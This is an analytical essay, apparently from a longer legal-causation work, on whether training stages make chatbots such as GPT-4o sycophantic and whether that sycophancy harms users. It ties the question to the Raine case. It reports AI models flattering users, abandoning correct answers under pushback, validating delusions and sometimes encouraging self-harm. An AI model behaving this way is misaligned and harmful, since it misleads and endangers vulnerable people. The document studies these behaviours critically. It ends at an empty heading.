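*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion on three small open models whose developers had published checkpoints from each training stage. In the first test, the model answered maths and medical questions and then faced increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the second, a user described their background and beliefs and asked which side of an argument the model supported. The third used requests for advice and counted replies that validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's premise. Each cell below gives the percentage of sycophantic replies after each stage: pretraining,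 fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or spares the user in advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

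Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's final stage produced the largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test. That stage rewards answers whose correctness a program can check, so human approval doesn't explain the increase.

Yang and colleagues report that, before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after it. This somewhat overstates the share, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree half the time on the opinion test. If we count only agreement above 50 per cent, Tülu 3 had about 83 per cent of its later sycophancy before preference training.

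In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the same OLMo 3 model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study could answer, and followed each correct answer with one of eleven short challenges, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent after it.

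The difference probably comes from the tests. Yang's team used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, and OLMo 3 already gave in to them about 60 per cent of the time before preference training. A short challenge gives the model less reason to change its answer, so the starting rate is lower and an increase is easier to detect.

Yao and colleagues found another reason why studies disagree. They examined thirteen checkpoints from five model families and measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how far a user's claim moved it:

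gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the answer a user suggests only if the user's claim shifts its preference by at least as much as it originally favoured its first choice over that answer. Training after pretraining multiplied the first choice's lead over the second by roughly two to twenty. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often even though the user's claim shifts its preference just as much. An expert who counts only changed answers could wrongly conclude that the user's claim does not influence the model.

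By this measure, every model already deferred to a claim in the question straight after pretraining, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects mostly emerged after pretraining. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models usually kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise found that pretrained models generally cave much less.

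An expert who testifies about where "sycophancy" comes from therefore has to say which behaviour they mean. Adam Raine's parents complain mostly about validation, which the advice test comes closest to measuring. In all three of Yang's models, emotional validation jumped during fine-tuning on example answers, while acceptance of the user's premise was already common after pretraining. If GPT-4o developed in the same way, an expert who attributed its validating replies to preference ratings would be blaming the wrong stage of training. But the advice test consists of ordinary personal questions, and its results may not carry over to long conversations with a suicidal teenager.

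Even a clear jump between checkpoints doesn't show which part of the training stage caused it, or rule out an indirect effect from outside that stage. Much of the fine-tuning data in Yang's study came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training. Those models' sycophancy could have passed into the example answers, so preference training might be partly responsible for an increase that appears during fine-tuning, one stage earlier. The same could happen at OpenAI, which also fine-tunes on answers from existing models.

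### Retraining with one ingredient changed

The most direct way to test whether part of the training produced a behaviour is to retrain the model without that part, or with a different version of it, and keep everything else the same. Blank and colleagues did this with OLMo 3's preference training, which uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

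In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model is generally better, but it was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to a user's challenge. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the tiny model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The prompts, answers and training method were the same in both runs.

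The team then trained fifteen models on answers written by different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates. The training data more than doubled the model's sycophancy, but a lawyer who read through it looking for flattery would have found almost none. Only 11 of some 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones, 5.9 per cent against 6.4 per cent.

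The contrast between the two answers seems to matter more than the preferred answers. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from contrasts between answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how training on a reward can amplify agreement. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

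π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and that every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68, so the trained model agrees about 40 per cent of the time. With β = 2, it agrees about 65 per cent of the time. If the earlier model never agreed, there would be nothing to amplify.

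The team tested how often real rewards favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it also means that optimising a reward can make a model less sycophantic.

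Retraining is expensive, though an investigator usually needs to repeat only the disputed stage. Training is also partly random, so one retrained copy can't establish a small effect. Blank's team tested only factual questions, on models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their results show that apparently neutral preference data can make a model give in to users, but not that OpenAI's data did.

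### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of a training example without retraining. Suppose training has found parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples. For the fragment-by-fragment prediction described earlier, the loss is the negative log-probability of the text. If someone removes example z, the loss on a reply q changes by approximately

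(1/N) · ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The two gradients, written ∇L, describe how small changes to the parameters would affect the loss on q and on z. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply the loss over the whole dataset rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If q is a sycophantic reply, a positive result means that removing z from the training data would make that reply less likely.

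The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for large neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the formula with actual retraining and found a good match for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but a poor one for neural networks. For neural networks, the formula approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function, which describes the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they already were. This is a smaller, more local change than retraining from the beginning, and people who make claims about different training data usually mean full retraining.

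In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was spread across many training texts instead of concentrated in a few. They examined only pretrained models, so their results don't cover the later training stages that most claims about sycophancy concern.

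Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores could help find corrupted feedback labels. They took 15,000 human comparisons, reversed about 4 per cent of the labels to favour sycophantic answers, and trained a reward model on the result. Given one reversed label and one untouched label at random, influence scores ranked the reversed one as more suspicious about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That could help a reviewer decide which labels to read first, but it falls well short of proving that a particular label made a chatbot sycophantic.

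Influence functions have had mixed results at best on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor performance in most settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues retrained small models on controlled datasets and got somewhat better results. The "influential" examples were relevant on average, though they didn't always have the property under study. In the *Concept Influence* experiments (2026), influence functions were worse than methods using the model's internal activity at finding fine-tuning data that increased sycophancy.

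A more accurate formula also wouldn't solve the problem of redundant examples. Blank and colleagues tried to remove the sycophancy from OLMo 3's preference data with another tracing method, which compares internal activity. They filtered out up to 60,000 examples without reducing the behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen examples from the large-model and tiny-model pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the developers could have discarded more than 70 per cent of the dataset and still had an equally sycophantic model. Removing any one example changes nothing, so each fails the but-for test, even though the dataset as a whole caused the behaviour. An investigator therefore can't rule out the data just because no single example was responsible.

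### Strengthening or weakening an internal direction

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, and then add or subtract it while the model is writing:

h ← h + αv,

where h is the activations at one layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one suppresses it. In Anthropic's work on persona vectors, from 2025, Chen and colleagues found such directions automatically from a plain-language description of a trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Their method can control sycophancy and can also monitor a trait without changing it.

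Yang and colleagues built their own sycophancy direction by averaging the difference in activations between agreeing and disagreeing answers to 450 questions. On twenty new prompts, adding the direction raised sycophancy scores from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but barely changed OLMo 3's score. Subtracting it lowered all three scores, but only OLMo 3's drop was clearly larger than statistical noise.

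The team then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the sycophancy direction. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it about equally on average, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Yang's team takes this as further evidence against blaming preference training. The argument is weak for methods such as DPO, which train on the contrast between two answers. Blank's experiment with swapped labels showed that a small dataset can have a large effect if the contrast is consistent. In Yang's own data, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families.

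A direction that controls sycophancy may control other things too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that the direction it tested captured agreement in general, so weakening it could also make a model less willing to agree with true statements. The experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) had more success in changing sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery independently. An investigator should therefore check what else changes when the model becomes less sycophantic.

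Being able to steer a behaviour also doesn't show where it came from. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), steering with directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction achieved in one model, and 98 per cent in another. That result doesn't show that the models became sycophantic because their training contained too few judges. Work that Yao and colleagues cite found a sycophancy direction very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, and it was still there in the finished model. Finding such a direction in a released chatbot is therefore no evidence that preference training in particular caused the sycophancy. An investigator can make better use of steering by creating a less sycophantic copy of the model and replaying a recorded conversation with it.

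### Why an alignment method is harder to blame than a reward signal

RLHF includes the raters and their instructions, the prompts, the reward model, any other reward signals and how strongly training optimises for reward, so "RLHF made the model sycophantic" doesn't identify a specific cause. The effect of RLHF also depends on the starting model, as Shapira's formula shows. Two companies that both use RLHF can differ in almost all of these respects.

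DPO is simpler, but its results still vary widely. Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled the sycophancy of OLMo 3 but slightly reduced that of Tülu 3. When they replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled too. Yao's team found that OLMo 2 became more likely to give up its answers with every stage after pretraining, whereas Tülu 3 gave up its answers most often after fine-tuning and less often after DPO. A company accused of using a dangerous method could fairly point to models that became less sycophantic after the same method.

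The effect of a single reward signal is much easier to isolate than that of a whole training method. The company can train the same model on the same data without the signal and measure the difference in behaviour. To test a whole method, someone first has to choose a replacement, and the measured difference may depend more on the replacement than on the original method.

Interactions between training changes make it harder to blame a single signal, but that signal can still be a cause. OpenAI says that its April changes looked beneficial individually. The thumbs-up signal might therefore have been harmless alone but made the update sycophantic in combination with the others. If the update would not have become sycophantic without the signal, the signal was a but-for cause, whatever the other changes contributed. OpenAI also chose to combine the changes, so the difficulty of blaming any one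 of them doesn't excuse the combination.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers without the weights or training data can still measure how a chatbot behaves. If the company offers several versions, they can send each one the same prompts many times and compare the replies. If it offers only the latest version, they can run a fixed set of prompts regularly and look for a sudden change after an update. Testing through the company's developer interface, where testers can usually supply their own system prompt, makes it less likely that a hidden instruction explains the result. Such tests can show that an update changed the model, but not which adjustment was responsible, because OpenAI's updates combine many of them.

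Outsiders can also test a suspected mechanism on open models. If adding a reward signal like OpenAI's repeatedly made open models more sycophantic, that signal would become a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy. This would be evidence of what such a signal can do, but the variation between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 is a good reason not to treat it as proof of what happened at OpenAI.

With access to the final weights, researchers could measure the model properly and steer it. But Yang and colleagues point out that they could not have compared training stages or analysed the training data with the final weights alone. Lawyers who want to prove this first link should therefore also ask for the checkpoints before and after each stage, the reward signals and their weightings, the preference data with a record of which people or models wrote the answers, and the results for any changes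 the company tested separately.

OpenAI has published none of this for the versions of GPT-4o that Adam Raine used. Its detailed explanation covers the later update, and the controlled experiments were run on other companies' models. Together they make it plausible that training gave the versions he used a sycophantic tendency, but they can't show which training stage or reward signal was responsible.

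## Showing that the behaviour can harm people

A lawyer who proves that training made GPT-4o sycophantic still has to show general causation, meaning that a more sycophantic chatbot can raise the rate of delusion, dependence, self-harm or some other injury among its users. No ethics committee would allow the experiment imagined earlier, in which distressed people use either a flattering chatbot or a plainer one, so researchers have relied on simulations, trials that measure milder outcomes in ordinary adults, and studies of people who had already come to harm.

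### A model of delusional spiralling

Some people who spend long hours with chatbots become convinced of outlandish things, such as that they have made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a chatbot's agreement could lead to such beliefs. The user in the model is "Bayesian", meaning she changes her beliefs exactly as much as probability theory prescribes for the evidence she thinks she has.

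She is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts by giving each answer a 50 per cent chance. In the model, the true answer is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
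2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
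4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Every claim multiplies the odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 in favour of the side it supports. If she hears twelve more claims for danger than for safety, her odds go from even to 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1. She is then more than 99 per cent confident in the falsehood, which the team counts as a "catastrophic" spiral. The first step creates the feedback, because the more she believes in the danger, the more often she mentions it and the more support she gets.

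The team varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. Catastrophic spirals hardly ever happened with no sycophancy (π = 0), were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and happened in half of the conversations at π = 1. At π = 1 the user never gets any real information, so she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every level, so the agreement did damage beyond that of the false claims themselves.

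Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements, so a sycophantic reply gave whichever of two true facts better supported the user's opinion. Spirals became rarer, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline once π reached 0.1. Spirals persisted because the chatbot selected which fact to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one of the two facts seems to support her is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a fact picked at random. She mistakes the selected fact for a random one, so a series of accurate statements can lead her to a false conclusion. A company therefore can't refute a claim of this kind just by showing that everything its chatbot said was true.

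Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. In this version, she tried to work out how sycophantic it was and spiralled much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. The truthful sycophant misled this wary user more often than the lying one, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot says only true things.

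The simulation shows that a chatbot's agreement can be enough to make a user certain of something false, even if she reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. This weakens the argument that only an already deluded person could be led astray this way. The simulation doesn't measure how often this happens to real users. The team chose settings that seemed plausible rather than basing them on user data, and the simulated user has no friends, doctor or newspaper to correct her. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which seems doubtful because a stubborn person who talks to her sister every evening might do better. The model also represents only confident false belief, not psychotic illness or suicide.

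### What the randomised trials measured

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

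After the live conversation about their own quarrels, the sycophantic group rated themselves about 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the effect was roughly two to three times as large on willingness to repair the relationship and up to twice as large on feeling in the right. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

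These experiments don't show whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that Cheng's team compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one, so some of the difference may come from the second chatbot challenging people rather than the first flattering them. Conlon and Schwardmann's own trial included people who used no chatbot. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

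The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but even the most sycophantic version didn't push people significantly further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

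The two trials are compatible. More sycophancy did some harm in both, but a sycophantic chatbot could still be better than no chatbot if it gave people useful information. Neither result applies easily to a person in despair, who may need someone to disagree with him far more than he needs facts about investments.

Detecting effects that build up over time requires a longer trial. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. The sycophantic group reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Their preference for seeking personal advice from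 friends and family instead of the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller. But they spent as much time with other people and felt as well understood by them as the neutral group did, and their emotional well-being was no worse.

This trial is unusually relevant to *Raine* because every chatbot in it ran on a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. However, OpenAI may have been running a different version in ChatGPT, and the trial's chatbots retained nothing between conversations, while his saved notes. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the chatbots' sycophancy through instructions and, for the neutral chatbot, by removing validating language in a second pass. Their results therefore concern how sycophantic replies affect people, regardless of what made the model produce them.

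In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed a related trait by adding or subtracting an internal direction, the technique described in the previous section. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and treated the user as a friend. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

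The relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended than the relationship-avoiding ones did. They also raised people's intentions to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. But people liked them less as the weeks went on. On emotional health, a composite of standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and well-being, the difference between the two kinds of chatbot was zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations).

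That is fairly good evidence against a noticeable effect on the average adult's mental health within a month, but it tells us almost nothing about rare disasters. If, to use an invented figure, one user in a thousand had a crisis in a given month, we would expect two crises in a trial of 2,000 people, and even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance. These trials measured attitudes, intentions and scores on questionnaires. None of them counted delusions, suicide attempts or hospital admissions, and none enrolled suicidal teenagers.

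### Studies of people who came to harm

Evidence about severe harm comes from people who chose how much to use a chatbot, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) briefly describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were nevertheless lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Heavy use may have made them lonely, but lonely people may also talk to chatbots more. Every study of distressed users that lacks random assignment has the same problem.

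The most detailed logs come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The team collected conversations from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and used a language model to label all 391,562 messages. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the team's definition. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The definition of sycophancy is broad, though, and includes summarising what a user has just said to show understanding, as a good listener would.

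Moore and colleagues didn't compare people who became deluded with heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots also flatter those heavy users in 70 per cent of messages, sycophancy doesn't distinguish the two groups. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which was sensible for describing delusional conversations, but a study of causes needs those logs.

The team also manually checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. This is a serious failure rate, but the percentages don't measure whether those replies changed what anyone did.

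*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) gets closer to showing cause and effect by following conversations over time. Its statistical model predicts each side's delusional messages from earlier ones. The researchers compared a version in which influence runs both ways with one in which the chatbot does not influence the user. The two-way version fitted far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters, where about 8 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

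The chatbot's earlier messages help to predict what the user says next, as we would expect if the chatbot were feeding the delusion. Because this design compares people with themselves, fixed differences such as family history matter less, but an illness changes from week to week. As someone becomes more unwell, they may write more delusional messages and provoke more delusional replies. Each would then help to predict the other even if the replies had no effect on them.

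A larger collection has less detail about each person. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, about themselves or someone they knew. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. About a third of the people had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 6 per cent had a psychotic disorder.

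Most of the 86 cases with a known date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that a GPT-4o update was overly sycophantic, and that ChatGPT began to remember across conversations the same month. The update does not explain a six-month cluster well, since OpenAI withdrew it within days. The memory feature is a better candidate because it remained in place. But the group began collecting these reports in August 2025, and people are more likely to report recent experiences. Chatbot use was also growing. The researchers call their findings a preliminary signal and not evidence of causality.

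Psychiatric records don't depend on people volunteering their own stories. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a Danish study that searched doctors' notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers judged that 38 of these patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions (11 patients). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of such notes has clearly risen over time, but more patients were using chatbots and more doctors may have started asking about them.

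A proper comparison would follow patients with the same diagnosis who didn't use chatbots and see whether their delusions worsened less often. Even without that comparison, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, can reasonably urge people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful with chatbots. A doctor may warn patients on evidence that wouldn't satisfy a court, because a needless warning does little harm.

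The content of a delusion is also weak evidence of its cause. Belief that the AI was conscious was the most common theme in the delusional cases that Morrin's team studied, at 46 per cent. But *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes how people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. Someone who would once have feared messages from a satellite may now believe that ChatGPT is sending them. Drugs complicate other cases. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for example, the chatbot confirmed beliefs that drugs had probably caused.

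### OpenAI's figures on distress

OpenAI has the most data on the subject and has published a few numbers from it. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the following estimates.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
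| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. These figures describe how many distressed people talk to ChatGPT in a given week, not how many it made distressed. They would be well above zero even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, because people in distress use it too. To learn anything about causation, one would need the same measurement for similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

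The figures are also unreliable measurements of distress. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives from its detection system, and these matter a lot when the condition is rare. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1 per cent, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The system could just as well miss people in distress, since someone can plan a suicide without saying so explicitly.

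We could learn more from a change of model than from the totals. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65 per cent fewer replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. If such replies push people towards suicide, distressed users who got the update should have had crises less often than similar users who didn't yet have it. OpenAI published this estimate but nothing about what happened to the users.

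### Bradford Hill's considerations

Epidemiologists often have to judge causes they can't test by experiment, as they did with smoking. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill suggested nine things to consider: the strength of the association, its consistency, its specificity, whether the suspected cause came before the harm, whether a larger dose does more harm, biological plausibility, coherence with what else is known, experimental evidence, and analogy. They are aids to judgement rather than a scoring system, and only the order of events is essential.

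In Morrin's reports, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was 4 months, which suggests that use usually came before the symptoms. However, the two figures come from different subsets of the reports, and a psychotic illness can start months before the family notices it.

The evidence for clinical harm is weakest on strength of association, which can't be measured without a comparison group. It seems better on consistency, since chat logs, support-group reports and hospital records all include delusions that a chatbot encouraged, though these sources overlap more than they appear to. Moore and colleagues got some of their logs through the Human Line Project, which also supplied Morrin's reports, so the same people could be in both studies. The Danish hospital records are the most independent source, but they contain only eleven cases of worsening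 delusions.

Specificity does not help here, because psychosis and suicide have many causes, and the same chatbots also seem to be linked with isolation, divorce and job loss. But this consideration is often uninformative, even for established causes such as smoking, which also causes many diseases.

A chatbot with more of a harmful trait may not do more harm. In Kirk's trial, attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model and fell when the researchers turned the trait up further. In Chandra's simulation, wary users were safer with a blatantly sycophantic chatbot than with a subtly sycophantic one. If real users behave this way, the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o wasn't necessarily the most dangerous, and a plaintiff whose relative used a version from before the April update doesn't have a much weaker case. But a plaintiff also can't prove high risk just by pointing to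 a high sycophancy score.

The strongest part of the case is that the harm is plausible, though the risk could still be negligible. Chandra's simulation gives a clear mechanism for false beliefs, and Moore and colleagues cite psychological theories in which uncritical validation helps to turn an overvalued idea into a delusion. For depression, a close human analogy is what psychologists call "co-rumination", in which friends, often adolescents, keep validating each other's negative thoughts. Chandra's team cites research connecting it with rising anxiety and depression. Co-rumination resembles the complaint in *Raine* more than any of the delusion cases do.

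Coherence is hard to assess. If chatbots caused many new cases of psychosis, hospital admissions for first episodes might have risen as chatbot use spread, but none of these studies checked. A small increase could go unnoticed among cases with other causes. Experiments support the claim that chatbots can change attitudes and attachment, but nobody has experimental evidence on clinical harm.

### Which harms have support

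The best-supported effect is on judgement. Sycophantic replies can make people surer that they are right in a quarrel and less willing to make up, although the effect in live conversations is modest and doesn't extend to every kind of decision. Emotional attachment also has reasonable support, but the strongest evidence for it concerns a friendly, relationship-seeking manner rather than agreement. In Ibrahim's trial, sycophancy shifted people only slightly towards the chatbot as a source of advice, which falls well short of clinical dependence.

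For delusions, general causation is plausible but unproven. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the present evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The case for worsening seems stronger than the case for new illness, since it is easy to see how validation could strengthen a belief that somebody already holds. The clinicians in Morrin's study suspected a first mental illness in 45 per cent of reports, but their agreement on this was poor, and many people don't know they are vulnerable until they become ill.

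The claim that sycophancy raises the rate of suicide has the weakest support. It rests on a handful of deaths, some disturbing transcripts and an analogy with human friendships. A plaintiff who blames dangerous information instead of sycophancy needs other evidence, such as research on access to suicide methods.

Applying group findings to one person requires a relative risk, the rate of harm among exposed users divided by the rate among unexposed users. Only Kirk's trial comes close to providing one. The researchers sorted participants by how their feelings had changed over the month, and 23 per cent showed a pattern they called dependency formation, in which people liked the chatbot less but grew sadder to leave it. The odds of this pattern were 1.28 times as high with the relationship-seeking versions as with the relationship-avoiding ones, which amounts to one extra case for every 23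 people.

An odds ratio overstates the relative risk when an outcome is common. These two figures imply that about 21 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other showed the pattern, a relative risk of roughly 1.2. When the researchers combined a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional conversations, the odds ratio was 1.70 and there was one extra case for every 11 people, which gives a relative risk of about 1.5.

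Neither number would be usable in *Raine*. The outcome is a pattern in ratings, not an illness, the trait is not sycophancy, and the comparison is with a deliberately cold chatbot that few companies would sell. The participants were adults who talked for at most ten minutes a day, while Adam Raine was sixteen and talked for hours. No study has yet estimated the relative risk of delusion, self-harm or suicide from using a more sycophantic chatbot rather than a less sycophantic one. OpenAI is best placed to do this, because it releases new models to some users before others and already scans conversations for signs of crisis.

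## From group rates to the probability of causation in one case

Suppose OpenAI did measure that relative risk and published it. A family that sues over a death would still need the probability of causation (PC), the probability that somebody who was exposed to a suspected cause and came to harm would have escaped the harm without the exposure. In the notation of the aspirin example, this is

PC = P(R₀ = 0 | E = 1, R₁ = 1).

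E = 1 means that the person used the more sycophantic version of a chatbot. R₁ now stands for whether the person comes to harm with that version, and R₀ for whether they come to harm with the less sycophantic version used for comparison. As in the aspirin example, only R₀ is unknown.

Several factors can each have a high probability of having caused the same harm. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, describe Ted, who smoked for twenty years beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. His cancer may have required both the smoking and the polluted air, so the probabilities for the two causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. Likewise, if there is a 70 per cent probability that a chatbot user's earlier illness caused their death, the probability that the chatbot caused it can still be higher than 30 per cent.

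### What a perfect trial leaves open

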